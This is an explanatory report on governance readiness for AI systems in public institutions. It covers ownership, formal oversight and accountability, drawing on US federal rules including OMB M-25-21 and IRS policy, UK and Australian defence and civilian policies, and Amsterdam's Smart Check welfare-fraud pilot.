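# Governance readiness before deploying AI in public institutions: ownership, oversight and accountability

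## What readiness means when a public institution adopts an AI system

Government departments, schools, hospitals and armed forces use AI systems for work ranging from drafting letters to selecting people for investigation. An institution has governance readiness when it has settled, before such a system starts to affect anyone, who answers for the system, who can refuse or stop it, and who has the legal authority to make the decisions it will influence. An institution can buy a system that works well without having settled any of these questions.

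The scale of adoption is easiest to see in the United States, where most federal agencies publish a yearly inventory of their AI use cases. A use case is one use of AI for one purpose in one institution, so a chatbot that answers tax questions and the same software sorting job applications would be two use cases. In *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), Brookings, a Washington think tank, counted more than 3,600 use cases at 41 agencies in 2025, 69% more than in 2024 and five times the 2023 figure. The growth is less certain than it looks, because agencies fill in the inventories themselves and some of the rise probably reflects clearer reporting instructions. Where agencies gave a stage of development, nearly 60% of the use cases were in a pilot or at an earlier stage, so the agencies had yet to decide whether to deploy them fully.

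### An invented benefits office

A hypothetical benefits office handles 40,000 claims a month. It buys an AI system from a supplier, and the system flags 2,000 claims a month as suspect. Staff review the flagged claims and decide whether to stop payment. The system does not stop any payments itself.

These facts do not establish how many of the flags are right, whether the staff have time to check 2,000 files properly, who at the office could switch the system off, or what a claimant will hear about why the money stopped.

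### Three different questions

Someone who calls this office "ready for AI" could mean that the model works, that the office is generally good with AI, or that it is ready to use this particular system on all 40,000 claims. If one of these is true, that is only weak evidence that the others are.

To find out whether the model works, evaluators measure how often its flags are right, whether the errors fall more heavily on some groups, and how performance holds up on unfamiliar data. They may record the results in a model card, a short document on a model's behaviour, intended use and limits. This testing is necessary because a system that flags people at random will do harm even in an office with excellent governance. But test results aren't enough to establish readiness. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, warns against treating benchmark scores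 as proof of reliability inside an institution, though the article is a synthesis of other people's reports and includes no original tests.

General capability with AI depends on skills, budgets, infrastructure and habits across a whole organisation, and consultants and academics have built "maturity models" to rate it. GAO (2026), the audit office of the US Congress, rated itself in this way on the five pillars of its AI strategy, which include an AI-ready workforce and continuous monitoring of costs and performance. It rated every pillar as either "foundational" (exploratory and early) or "developing" (more structured). A rating like that helps with hiring and budgets, but the head of a benefits office can't use it to decide whether to switch on a particular flagging system next month.

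Legara, Jose and Martinez (2026), in *Beyond Model Readiness*, put the remaining question this way: "is this institution ready to deploy this system at this scope?" They propose a framework for answering it, Institutional Alignment Readiness, and they came to it through two projects in a large public school system that they do not name. (All three work at the AI research centre of the Philippine Department of Education.)

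One project estimates young pupils' body measurements from ordinary photographs so that schools can refer children who may need help. The team had its first data and an early model within two months. Extending data collection to more schools took more than six additional months, because the team had to negotiate approval and access at many sites and work around the school calendar. The system has since reached roughly a dozen schools. The other project analyses recordings of children reading aloud for signs of early learning risk. It grew out of an earlier plan that failed because the necessary data did not exist. Before allowing wider use, internal reviewers demanded several things that a better model could not provide: limits on who could see the risk scores, safeguards against stigmatising labels, formal routes for referring children to qualified staff, and a plan for continuing the project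 through changes of leadership.

Two cases reported by insiders can't show how common this is, and Legara and colleagues do not treat them as validation of their framework. The questions also overlap somewhat. One obstacle in the photograph project was that the training data came from too narrow a range of schools, so arguably nobody had yet shown that the model worked for children at other schools. A problem in the institution (it couldn't get the data) can therefore also become a problem in the model.

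### From proposal to full deployment

A use case normally starts when someone proposes AI for a problem. The institution then builds or buys a system and validates it internally on past or parallel cases, where the output affects no one. It next runs a limited pilot on a restricted number of real cases before moving to full deployment. Legara and colleagues attach a verdict to each step, so an institution may be not ready, ready for internal validation, ready for a limited pilot, or ready for broader deployment. The US federal labels are slightly different. *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), sorts use cases into pre-deployment (still in development or acquisition), pilot, deployed and retired.

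For the public, the most important boundary is between internal validation and the pilot. Deployment begins when a system's output starts to affect the institution's real work or the people it serves, so a pilot on live cases is deployment, whatever its label in the inventory.

US federal rules are looser here. OMB memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, requires agencies to test a high-impact use and complete an impact assessment (a documented study of whom the system may harm) before they deploy it. A use is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety, even if a human oversees the decision. By Brookings' count, agencies listed 445 such uses in 2025. Pilots are exempt from the minimum safeguards if they are small and short, the agency's chief AI officer certifies them, people can opt in or out "when possible", and the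 agency applies the safeguards where practicable. The exemption is reasonable in that some faults only show up in live use. But people in the pilot face those faults with fewer guaranteed protections, and some pilots, such as fraud checks, probably could not let people opt out.

Amsterdam's Smart Check, a model for identifying welfare applications that deserved investigation, is the closest real case to the invented benefits office. The city disclosed enough about it for outsiders to follow each stage. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* covers the technical side, and Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) covers the people.

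The City of Amsterdam trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, using 15 variables and leaving out gender, nationality and age. For internal validation, it ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had experts reinvestigate the flagged ones, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship 30% more often than citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. The team then gave different weights to different groups in the training data, and most of that gap disappeared. In its public register of algorithms, the city listed its bias analysis among the advantages of the new approach and committed to deciding after the pilot whether the approach was better for residents.

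The pilot, which Lighthouse Reports dates to June to August 2023, affected real applicants, whom investigators could ask for bank statements, summon or visit at home. The city put nearly 1,600 applications through the model, and the bias returned in the opposite direction. The model now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than foreigners. Investigations mostly increased, although the aim had been to reduce them, and the model was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. Part of the explanation is that the threshold for a flag was probably too low, because more than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers ordinarily flagged only about 7% of people. Lighthouse Reports found the reversed bias harder to explain.

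Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, but the Pulitzer Center says a human reviewed each application alongside it. The difference matters because, without parallel human review, the institution can't tell from the pilot whether the model works better than the screening it replaced.

Rutger Groot Wassink, who ran social affairs for Amsterdam, stopped the city's pilot at the end of November 2023. The city had by then spent an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 on a contract with the consultancy Deloitte, and members of the team wanted more time (the project manager suggested 12 months). Legara and colleagues worry that institutional gaps often emerge only after a pilot has begun, when the money is committed and reversal is "politically difficult". Amsterdam did reverse, but it is only one case, and it depended on an official who had the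 authority to end the project and was willing to use it.

### The parties

Six parties recur in almost every deployment, and Smart Check had a version of each.

| Party | Role | In Smart Check |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Builds, sells or maintains the system | The city's own teams |
| Receiving institution | Puts the system to use, whoever built it | The city's welfare department |
| Owner | Answers by name for the use case's results and has the authority to change or stop it | Groot Wassink comes closest |
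| Front-line staff | Handle individual cases with the system's output in front of them | Caseworkers and investigators |
| Oversight body | Reviews the system and, if its mandate allows, refuses or stops it | The city council and data protection bodies, with differing powers |
| Affected person | Lives with the result | Welfare applicants |

Amsterdam was unusual in supplying its own AI system. According to Brookings, contractors were involved in 72% of the fully deployed US federal AI use cases for which agencies disclosed the system's origin.

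Being consulted did not always bring power over the outcome. The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and Deloitte all approved the project. The Participation Council, a 15-member advisory group that included benefit recipients and their advocates, did not. It secured changes, including fewer variables and the removal of age, but the city continued the experiment after the group wrote in March 2022 that it should end. Elected councillors learned of the pilot only in March 2023, the month the city planned to start it.

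### What accountability requires

Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, complained that the word "accountability" had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions", and proposed a narrower meaning that an observer can check. In this sense, accountability is a relationship between an actor, who may be an official or a whole organisation, and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

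At the benefits office, the actor might be the director, and the forum might be a court, an audit office or a committee of parliament. In the account, the director would explain why the office stopped a particular payment, or why it relied on the flags at all. The forum could judge the explanation inadequate, and the consequences could range from an order to restore the money to the director's resignation.

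Scholars dispute whether the definition of accountability should include the possibility of consequences, and some would settle for reporting and debate. Bovens includes it, arguing that this possibility, even if no consequences follow, separates being held to account from volunteering information. The consequences can be informal, and the forum need not impose them itself. An ombudsman often has no power to punish anyone but can still secure redress, and an audit office exposes waste so that parliament can press the minister.

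Neither publishing information nor consulting people meets this test, though both can pass for accountability. No particular forum has to examine published information, so Amsterdam's entry in the algorithm register provided only transparency. Consultation gathers views before a decision but involves no justification, judgement or consequences, which fairly describes the Participation Council's position. Groot Wassink's appearances before the city council come much closer, because the official had to explain the decision to people who could question and condemn it. Groot Wassink told them that a pilot with such bias would have been very difficult to justify. Bovens notes that actors often adjust their conduct because they expect a bad verdict, and that seems to have happened here.

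Forums also face what Bovens describes as the problem of many hands, in which outsiders struggle to work out who contributed what to an organisation's conduct. An AI system adds more contributors. For example, a supplier may train the model, an analyst choose the threshold, a manager sign the contract and a caseworker stop the payment. If a claimant is harmed and no forum can make any of them answer for it, there is an accountability gap. Accountability concerns conduct that has already taken place, so readiness partly means making sure in advance that the actor, the forum and the records will exist when somebody needs them.

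### Why public bodies are not like firms

A firm that buys a bad system also has problems with responsibility. Public bodies face three further constraints.

Public institutions need a legal basis for what they do. Public Law for Everyone's *Muddled thinking in the Supreme Court on the "third source" of governmental authority* (2013) quotes the English judge Laws, who said in a 1995 case, *ex parte Fewings*, that individuals may do anything the law does not prohibit, but whatever a public body does "must be justified by positive law". The legal scholar Bruce Harris does not accept so strict a rule and has argued for a "third source" of governmental authority alongside statute and the prerogative (the executive's inherited powers). The dispute probably matters little for a benefits office, since its power to stop payments will normally come from legislation, and buying software does not enlarge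 that power.

Public institutions also have to give reasons for their decisions. The Welsh Government's *Making good decisions* (2021), a guide to judicial review, lists the duty to give reasons among the grounds on which people can challenge a public decision in court, along with the requirement to stay within the scope of the power. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) requires a welfare agency to give timely notice with detailed reasons before it ends someone's benefits, and to let the recipient contest the evidence in person first. The decision-maker should then state the reasons for the outcome and indicate the evidence behind it. An agency that could say only that an AI system flagged the claim would struggle to meet these requirements.

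The people who rely on a public institution often can't go elsewhere. A claimant can't switch benefits offices the way a customer can switch banks, though some people can change schools or hospitals. Infoplease's *Goldberg v. Kelly (1970)* quotes the Court's central worry, that cutting off aid during a dispute may take from an eligible person "the very means by which to live". The lack of alternatives also affects what the institution finds out. A shop that treats its customers badly loses sales and has a reason to ask why. When a benefits office wrongly stops a payment, its spending falls, at least at first, and it hears about the mistake mainly through appeals, complaints and audits.

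## Ownership: who answers for an AI system

If a benefits office learns of its mistakes mainly through appeals, complaints and audits, the person there who owns the AI system must be able to act on them. Groot Wassink came close to filling this role in Amsterdam.

Most institutions could point to somebody senior and call them the owner. Whether the person really owns the system depends on conditions that an outsider can check. At the invented benefits office, they would look like this:

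- The office can name one person who answers for the flagging system. "The fraud team" does not count, because a court or a committee of parliament needs somebody to question.
- That person can change the threshold for a flag, or switch the flags off, without winning a colleague's agreement first.
- They have a budget, or a firm claim on one, for testing, repairs and staff time.
- They know enough to judge whether the system is doing its job. They don't have to be able to build it, and they may rely on advisers for the statistics.
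- A dated record shows who appointed them and which use case they own.
- When they leave, a named successor takes over and learns what risks came with the job.

American, British and Australian rules each cover some of these conditions, but none clearly covers all six. The budget seems especially easy to forget. The UK Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* (2024) note that "Responsible AI is not free", since skills, training and technical assurance cost money. An owner who can't pay for a retest can only shut down a system they doubt or leave it running.

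### People who are not the owner

Several other people have roles in the same system, and outsiders can easily mistake one of them for the owner. One is the policy owner, who writes the rules for every AI system in the institution. The IRS (2026), the US tax agency, gives that job to its chief data and analytics officer but leaves each use case to an official in the part of the agency that uses the system.

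The technical maintainer keeps the software working and may be the only person who knows how to turn it off. That knowledge doesn't give the maintainer the right to decide whether the benefits office should go back to choosing claims by hand. The data custodian answers for the records the system uses, but the flags could be wrong even if every record is accurate. The supplier has duties to the office under its contract, but the office still answers to claimants for using the product on them.

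The Digital Transformation Agency, which writes the Australian government's AI rules, suggests in its *Guidance for the artificial intelligence impact assessment tool* (2025) that agencies record such jobs separately. One entry might name the person who can start and stop the system in normal operation, and another the person who can halt it immediately to prevent harm. The agency also recommends spreading the jobs among several officers where feasible. In a small school, the head teacher may still have most of them. An owner doesn't need to do all this work, but needs the authority to direct the people who do.

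Being chief AI officer does not make someone the owner of a particular AI use, though the title may suggest it. According to the Australian Department of Finance's *Chief AI Officers* (2025), the government told agencies to appoint one by July 2026 to drive adoption, while a separate "accountable official" handles risk and compliance with the AI policy. The accountable official's post does not confer ownership of a particular use either. The department prefers two different people, and advises any agency that combines the posts to explain how one person will be "both advocate and guardian". The IRS largely combines the roles, since its chief data and analytics officer must both promote AI and oversee compliance. A chief AI officer might also be an awkward choice of owner, because switching a system off would count against the adoption they were hired to deliver.

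### The US tax agency's accountable official

The IRS policy of February 2026 requires each use case to have an "accountable agency official", generally an executive or manager. The official must be "trained and empowered" to identify, assess, reduce and accept risk, and is accountable for what the use case achieves for the agency's mission. Accepting a risk means approving the system knowing what could still go wrong.

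Suppose an IRS unit wants a model to help choose which tax returns to audit. An official must first approve the project, after the unit has documented the need and set money aside. The official then decides whether the use is high-impact. The IRS presumes that anything influencing audit selection is high-impact. Before the model affects real work, the official must accept the remaining risk, and the inventory must list their name and the approval date. If a high-impact model later performs badly, the same official must draw up and carry out a plan to discontinue it until it complies. Other bodies in the agency review some of these judgements, and only the Treasury can waive a safeguard.

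This is a strong design, provided the inventory is accurate. An auditor can find out who approved a system and when, and that official also has a duty to withdraw approval if problems arise. The design is weaker on succession. Acting officials can cover absences, but the IRS does not expressly require a permanent successor to accept the risks afresh. Teams must update inventory entries after meaningful changes and check them at least once a year, so a careless team could leave a departed official's name in place for months.

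### The UK's defence senior officers

The UK Ministry of Defence has put its named AI officers at a higher level. The UK government wrote in its 2022 defence AI strategy that there was "no single overall owner for AI in Defence". That is defensible for a technology used from the back office to the front line, but it does not establish who owns each system.

*Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), a binding directive from the UK Ministry of Defence, requires each major defence organisation to appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer. The ministry's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) reports that 17 organisations, from the Army to the UK Hydrographic Office, had nominated one by October 2025. These officers oversee training, set up governance and routes for escalating problems, and submit annual statements backed by auditable evidence. They are not responsible for technical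 delivery, operational deployment or system-level assurance (gathering the evidence that a particular system is fit to use). The ministry adds that they "do not own all organisational levers". An officer could therefore submit an accurate statement about the whole Army but not be the person who decides whether one of its planning tools stays in use.

While the planning tool is still a project, the best candidate for its owner is the Senior Responsible Owner, the official in charge of the project or programme. These officials must tell the senior officer about medium-risk and high-risk AI projects. The ministry says that local teams manage most risks and "SROs" escalate the more significant ones. But the project will end, and the tool may stay in use for years. The ministry also refers to "Senior Risk Owners", and Whittaker's *AI and Defence*, a law firm's summary of the ministry's 2026 handbook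 for AI practitioners, expands SRO as "Senior Responsible Officer". It is unclear whether these titles always refer to the same people.

The directive comes close to an ownership rule. For every agreed context of use, the organisation must set out who is "ultimately responsible and accountable" for the system's use, and it can choose which post that is. A system that operates outside acceptable bounds must come out of use until someone at the appropriate level has reviewed it, but the ministry does not specify who must withdraw it.

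The ministry has a reasonable argument for this design. Armed forces already have people who answer for equipment and safety, and a second hierarchy just for AI could blur who is responsible (the directive warns organisations against duplicating processes). But the argument depends on the existing posts covering the AI, and there is little public evidence that they do. The ministry's 2025 account summarises the senior officers' own statements and names no owner for any system. In those statements, all the officers identified the supply of suitably qualified and experienced people as a challenge, and the ministry found it to be the most significant one. This casts particular doubt on whether the knowledge condition is met.

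### Australia's use case owners

Australia's civilian agencies used to have a similar gap. Under the Digital Transformation Agency's *Standard for accountable officials*, each agency named someone to carry out the AI policy, but the policy did not make that official responsible for the agency's use cases. A new version of the policy took effect on 15 December 2025. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Strategy and oversight* gives agencies 12 months from that date to designate an "accountable use case owner" for every use case in scope, so it is too early to know whether the change has reduced mistakes.

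The Digital Transformation Agency's *Standard for accountability* lists the owner's duties, which are to register the use case, carry out an impact assessment, monitor and evaluate the system, and revalidate the assessment when necessary. The agency's register must include the owner's name and email address. However, the standard does not mention any authority to stop the system.

It also allows agencies to split ownership and recommends that they consider sharing it between business and technology staff. The Digital Transformation Agency has done this itself, making a system owner and an executive sponsor "together responsible" for safe use. At the benefits office, sharing would combine the head of claims' knowledge of claimants with a technologist's knowledge of the model. But the two may disagree about whether to switch the system off. Unless the record shows whose decision prevails, neither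 may be able to act, though both could be blamed.

Australia's Department of Defence, which is outside the civilian policy, comes closer to single ownership. Its *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026) makes one identifiable "Accountable Officer" answerable for an AI capability at each stage of its life cycle. A different officer may take over when the capability moves from acquisition into service, and the department must document the transfer.

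The table compares the American, British and Australian civilian posts against the six conditions.

| Condition | IRS accountable official | UK defence senior officer | Australian use case owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named person | For each use case | For each organisation | For each use case in scope, possibly shared |
| Authority to stop | Duty to discontinue failing high-impact uses | Not a stated power of the post | Not among the listed duties |
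| Budget | Not part of the definition | "Adequate resources" | Not part of the standard |
| Knowledge | Training | Suitable qualifications and experience | Own expertise or access to it |
| Record | Name and approval date | Nomination, plus annual statements by the organisation | Name and email address |
| Successor | Acting officials; no stated handover | Incoming officer accepts the risk | Owner may change; no stated handover |

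### Hard cases

Suppose a supplier adds an AI assistant to the word processor that the benefits office already uses. Nobody proposed a use case, so nobody appointed an owner. The UK Ministry of Defence exempts common office tools such as Microsoft's Copilot from its directive where their output carries little risk, and expects users to check that output. The Australian Digital Transformation Agency's *Appendix A* excludes incidental features such as grammar checks. Australian agencies may treat Copilot as one complex use case, with safeguards to match its riskiest use, or as several use cases with separate owners.

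Either approach works when the assistant only drafts letters. But a caseworker might start asking it to summarise claimants' files before deciding whether to stop their payments. The software is the same, but the office now has a new use case that influences decisions about people's income. The IRS wants its suppliers to warn the accountable official before they add AI features, but such a warning would not catch this change, because it is in what the staff do. Somebody needs to own the assistant as a whole and be responsible for noticing when one of its uses needs its own owner.

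A system shared by several agencies needs an owner in each, because each agency's use for its own purpose is a separate use case. Suppose the tax office hosts a fraud model that the benefits office also relies on. The owner at the benefits office can ignore the flags but probably can't alter the model, and the tax office might change the threshold without considering benefit claimants. Existing rules mostly cover paperwork. The Digital Transformation Agency asks Australian agencies that jointly lead a use case to nominate one as the contact point for the assessment. IRS units that share a use case should choose who maintains the inventory entry. Neither role carries any power over the system. The agencies could fix this with a written agreement that lets each owner disconnect their own agency and requires the host to give notice of changes.

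The person who leads the research is usually the obvious owner of a research prototype. The danger comes when other people start to depend on it. The UK Ministry of Defence expects more transfers from research and acquisition teams to operational organisations. Under its directive, the outgoing senior officer must ensure that the receiving organisation has accountability arrangements, and the incoming one must understand and accept the risk of using the product. Since these officers do not assure individual systems, the incoming officer must rely on evidence gathered by others. The Australian Department of Defence requires its officers to document and communicate a system's risks, limitations and controls before handover.

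All of this depends on somebody noticing the handover. If analysts get into the habit of consulting a prototype, nobody may ever formally take responsibility for it. Australian civilian agencies can run harmless early experiments without applying the policy, but should apply it once they are likely to proceed, so that they at least consider who owns the system before people depend on it.

An official who owns dozens of AI systems can meet every requirement on paper and still know little about any of them. Brookings' count of US federal use cases averages nearly 90 per agency, and the IRS lets one official own "one or more" with no maximum. An official who spent two hours a month on each of 40 use cases would need 80 hours a month, roughly half of a full-time job. The editorial in Social Cyber's *AI "Accountable Officials" In the APS* (2025) questions whether Australian agencies can sustain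 enough focus and capability if they add the chief AI officer role to an existing technology post.

Forty drafting tools may need less attention than one system that affects benefits, so counting systems isn't enough to show whether an official has too many. A better check is to pick a use case at random and ask the official what it got wrong last quarter and what they did about it. If the official can't answer, the institution should probably give some of the systems to other people. Deputies would help with the workload, but under the Australian Department of Defence's rules, a senior officer who delegates work remains accountable for it.

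The definition of an owner is hardest to apply to agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task in several steps by operating other software. A benefits office might deploy one to handle changes of address. The agent might read a tax record, update the housing department's file and then suspend a payment because the two addresses don't match. The benefits office set the task, so the agent's owner there should answer for the result. That owner can stop the agent but may have no authority to undo its change to the housing file, and the housing department may not know that an agent made the change.

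The UK Ministry of Defence requires its teams to consider failures that cascade between connected systems, and to make sure that dividing work between humans and AI leaves no accountability gap. The Australian Department of Defence makes the Accountable Officer responsible for choosing a suitable "control model", which covers how an AI system interacts with other systems. Neither explains who can order another office to reverse changes to its records. In one workable arrangement, the agent's owner in the benefits office could cut it off everywhere at once, while each department would control what the agent may access and log its actions. If nobody can stop the agent across all the systems it uses, it has no owner, even if the register lists one, and the office should restrict it to systems where somebody can stop it.

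### Whether a single owner becomes a scapegoat

Critics of single ownership can argue that it gives an institution someone convenient to blame, because many people shape what a system does but the register lists only one of them. The IRS lets business unit leaders decide who is "accountable". This is sensible because they know who runs what, but it could also tempt them to pick someone too junior to object.

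The UK Ministry of Defence holds that an AI system's behaviour is "not solely the responsibility of the operator or the duty holder" (the person with formal responsibility for safety). It wants named people for each contributing factor, such as the correctness of the training data. This is fairer to the individual, but a long list of names can bring back Bovens' problem of many hands. The Australian Government warns in its *Guidance for AI adoption* that AI's complexity can leave gaps "where no one takes clear responsibility for outcomes".

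The two positions can be combined. The Australian Department of Defence makes one officer accountable for the system at each stage, while everyone else remains accountable for their own contribution, even after they move on. Accountability in Bovens' sense also begins with an explanation, and the forum can conclude that the fault lay elsewhere. For example, a good owner could tell a parliamentary committee that they had asked for money to retest the system and that the director refused, so the committee would know to call the director.

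That reply only works if the owner has real control, so the conditions on authority, budget and knowledge protect the official as well as the public. The objection is right about an owner who has the title but none of those things, because that person would be a scapegoat if the system failed. It is also partly right about a well-equipped owner, who may have every formal power and still feel unable to stop a project that a minister has announced. Institutions could reduce the pressure by letting officials decline an appointment or record their objections before they accept the risk.

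## Formal oversight: who can refuse or stop a system

Someone other than the owner must be able to stop a system, because the owner may be under pressure to keep it or may have proposed it. Suppose the invented benefits office sets up a panel to review its flagging system. Whether the panel provides formal oversight depends on seven things.

The panel needs a written mandate that lists which systems it must review. Otherwise, the fraud team could decide that its own system doesn't need review. The panel should set its criteria before it sees any results. If it has already decided that at least 60% of flags must prove justified, the fraud team will find it harder to argue for 45% once the office has paid for the system. Members must have access to the evidence itself, including failed tests, because the people who want approval will usually be the ones who write the summary. Members shouldn't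 have helped to build the system, and their careers shouldn't depend on its success.

The panel must also have the power to refuse or stop the system, a power Amsterdam's Participation Council lacked. Stopping a live system is more urgent than refusing a proposal. At 2,000 flags a month, the benefits office would produce 6,000 more flags between quarterly meetings of the panel. The owner or an official on call should be able to suspend the system at once, and the panel should then decide whether to restart it.

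The remaining requirements are a record and a way to escalate disputes. The record covers what the panel saw, what it decided and why, so that a court or an auditor can check later. If the head of claims thinks the panel is wrong, one named person should be able to overrule the panel in writing, and the system should stay off until that happens.

Institutions can mistake monitoring, assurance and human review for oversight. Monitoring tracks a live system's performance. It should reveal a doubling in the share of wrong flags, but somebody else has to decide what to do about it. Assurance supplies evidence that a system is fit for use, and the panel judges that evidence. Human review deals with individual outputs, so a caseworker who rejects a wrong flag protects one claimant while the system goes on flagging others.

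An audit checks, usually from outside, whether the arrangements exist and work. In July 2026, the inspector general of the US health department announced an *Audit of HHS Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (HHS OIG, 2026) to determine whether the department had established AI governance that meets federal requirements. An inspector general can embarrass a department and recommend changes, but the department decides whether to switch off a system.

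### One approval at the US tax agency

The IRS policy of February 2026 divides oversight powers among a system's owner (which the policy calls the "accountable agency official"), an assurance team, a board and the Treasury's chief AI officer. For example, the owner of the model that helps choose which tax returns to audit might argue that it isn't high-impact.

OMB lists 15 kinds of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact, and the IRS has added audit selection as a sixteenth. A system's owner can rebut the presumption by finding that the output isn't "a principal basis" for the decision, for example because an examiner studies each return afresh. The owner must put the reasons in writing, send them to the chief data and analytics officer and record the finding in the inventory.

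The AI Assurance Team, which includes staff from the privacy office, the legal office, IT security and the research division, then does a second review. It tells the Data and Analytics Strategic Integration Board whether it agrees with the finding, but can't overturn it. The board makes the final ruling. The chief data and analytics officer, who co-chairs the board, can also override an owner's finding.

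If the board rules that the model is high-impact, the unit must put all of OMB's minimum safeguards in place or ask for an exception. For a pilot on live returns, the owner can request a certificate to go ahead without some of those safeguards. The team advises on the request and the board decides.

The owner needs a waiver for full deployment. The owner must argue in writing that the safeguard would either increase risks to safety or rights overall, or create an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The team and the board comment, but only the Treasury's chief AI officer can grant the waiver, and that officer can't delegate the power to anyone at the IRS. The owner must justify the waiver again every year, and the Treasury can revoke it at any time.

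| Question | Who makes the case | Who reviews it | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a presumed high-impact use really high-impact? | Owner | Assurance team | Board |
| Can a pilot run without some safeguards? | Owner | Assurance team | Board |
| Can a deployed system do without a safeguard? | Owner | Assurance team and board | Treasury's chief AI officer |
| Is the remaining risk acceptable? | Owner | Assurance team | Owner |

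Oversight at the IRS is weakest when the owner asks for no exceptions, because the same owner approves the start of the project and later accepts the risk of using the result. The assurance team must review the safeguards and record the outcome in the inventory before the owner signs, but the IRS gives it no explicit power to refuse. If a safeguard is missing, federal policy forbids the use. But if the impact assessment exists and the team thinks it understates the harm, the owner can apparently sign despite the team's objection.

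The review is still useful because the owner can't later claim ignorance and an auditor will find the objection on file. OMB also wants agencies to let officials accept risk at "the lowest appropriate level". A decent argument for this is that the official who answers for the results has a reason to weigh benefits as well as harms, whereas a separate board might refuse anything that could embarrass it. This argument is not decisive for audit selection, where the IRS gains from a more aggressive model and taxpayers suffer from its mistakes.

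Some uses may never reach the second review. The team's stated job is to check cases in which an owner accepts that a use belongs to a category presumed to be high-impact but argues that this particular use isn't. An owner who decides that the use belongs to no such category may avoid that check, although the chief data and analytics officer could still notice the entry in the inventory.

A use that is missing from the inventory is harder to catch. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an audit of the IRS, found that the inventory left out several AI-enabled tools for building criminal cases. Work on a system for spotting insider threats began in November 2022, but it didn't appear in the inventory until June 2025. The public sees even less, because as of June 2025 the IRS had marked 65 of the 126 active use cases as sensitive or as research exempt from publication.

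The assurance team also depends on the files it receives. The Treasury's tax inspector general examined five IRS AI use cases and found testing documents for only one, according to *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (2026) from FedScoop, a news site that covers US federal technology. Managers in the research division said staff had checked the data. They may well have, but a reviewer can't assess checks that weren't documented. The same division has members on the assurance team and is one of the two IRS units most involved with AI, according to GAO, so the team's independence has to be checked case by case.

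### The US minimum safeguards

The safeguards come from memorandum M-25-21, OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). For every high-impact use, an agency must:

- test the system before deployment against the results it expects in the real world (if the supplier withholds the model, the agency can query it and study the answers)
- complete an impact assessment, including comments from a reviewer inside the agency who took no part in development
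- monitor the live system for poor performance and harm
- train and assess the staff who operate it
- provide suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe that limits the harm if something goes wrong
- give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate"
- invite feedback from users and the public, where appropriate, and use it.

OMB gave agencies 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document all this. An agency then had to "safely discontinue" any high-impact use that fell short. This default is probably the strongest part of the policy, because people who want to keep a system running have to show that it complies. OMB also told the larger agencies to convene AI governance boards within 90 days, each with a chair at deputy secretary level or equivalent.

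Agencies answer to the White House for these duties. OMB notes that the memorandum creates no rights for the public, so a claimant probably couldn't sue merely because an agency had skipped an impact assessment. The memorandum also excludes AI that forms part of a national security system, which leaves much military use to other rules.

### Compliance since April 2026

Much of the public evidence comes from FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, for which reporters asked 28 agencies what they had done. The Department of Veterans Affairs, which had one of the largest workloads, filled in the compliance fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses and retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment. The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued every use that did not meet the standards. The deadline therefore seems to have stopped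 some systems, although these are the agencies' own accounts.

Other agencies' inventories were less reassuring. NASA told FedScoop that its only high-impact use had the proper guardrails, but its inventory showed that nobody had completed the independent review. The State Department's inventory had no information about appeals for its two remaining high-impact uses. Five departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, had neither replied nor published an update.

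Homeland Security published its updated AI inventory in July, more than three months late. The department has over 50 high-impact uses, and by then it had filled in most of the missing safeguard information. According to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers*, it had also retired the "Hurricane Score", which its immigration enforcement agency had used since 2019 to rate how likely noncitizens were to abscond.

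Some of the department's other changes reduced its documented safeguards. The enforcement agency moved a licence plate tool, operational since September 2025, back to the pilot stage and deleted its safeguard entries. It gave no reason for the change, which could bring the tool under the exemption for pilots. The border agency also downgraded an identity tool for travellers without explanation and deleted the safeguard information it had already supplied. FedScoop reported that an earlier inventory had shown immigration staff using Mobile Fortify, a biometric identification app, before its impact assessment was finished.

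The IRS was late too. After the tax inspector general's report in September, the agency promised to complete impact assessments for its deployed high-impact uses "as of November 2026", seven months after the deadline.

Few agencies have used waivers. The Department of Energy waived independent review for a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory, but its inventory lists the tool as not high-impact, in which case it needed no waiver. Waivers may be rare because agencies are meeting the requirements, or because they have found an easier way to avoid them. A waiver requires a risk assessment, yearly recertification and a report to OMB within 30 days, and it may cover only one safeguard. A finding that a use isn't high-impact requires a written explanation to the agency's own chief AI officer and removes all seven safeguards.

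### The argument over "principal basis"

The health department shows how much depends on classification. FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact.’* reports that the department classified only two of the nearly 450 AI uses in its inventory as high-impact, while Veterans Affairs classified 59% of its inventory that way. The health department had presumed that 13 other uses were high-impact, then decided they weren't. One of these helps staff extract information about the parents of children separated from their families. The department reasoned that the tool only pulls facts from notices and that its output isn't a principal basis for any decision. That could be right, and FedScoop doesn't establish that the department misclassified anything, but the department's explanations are only about two sentences long, which gives outsiders little to check.

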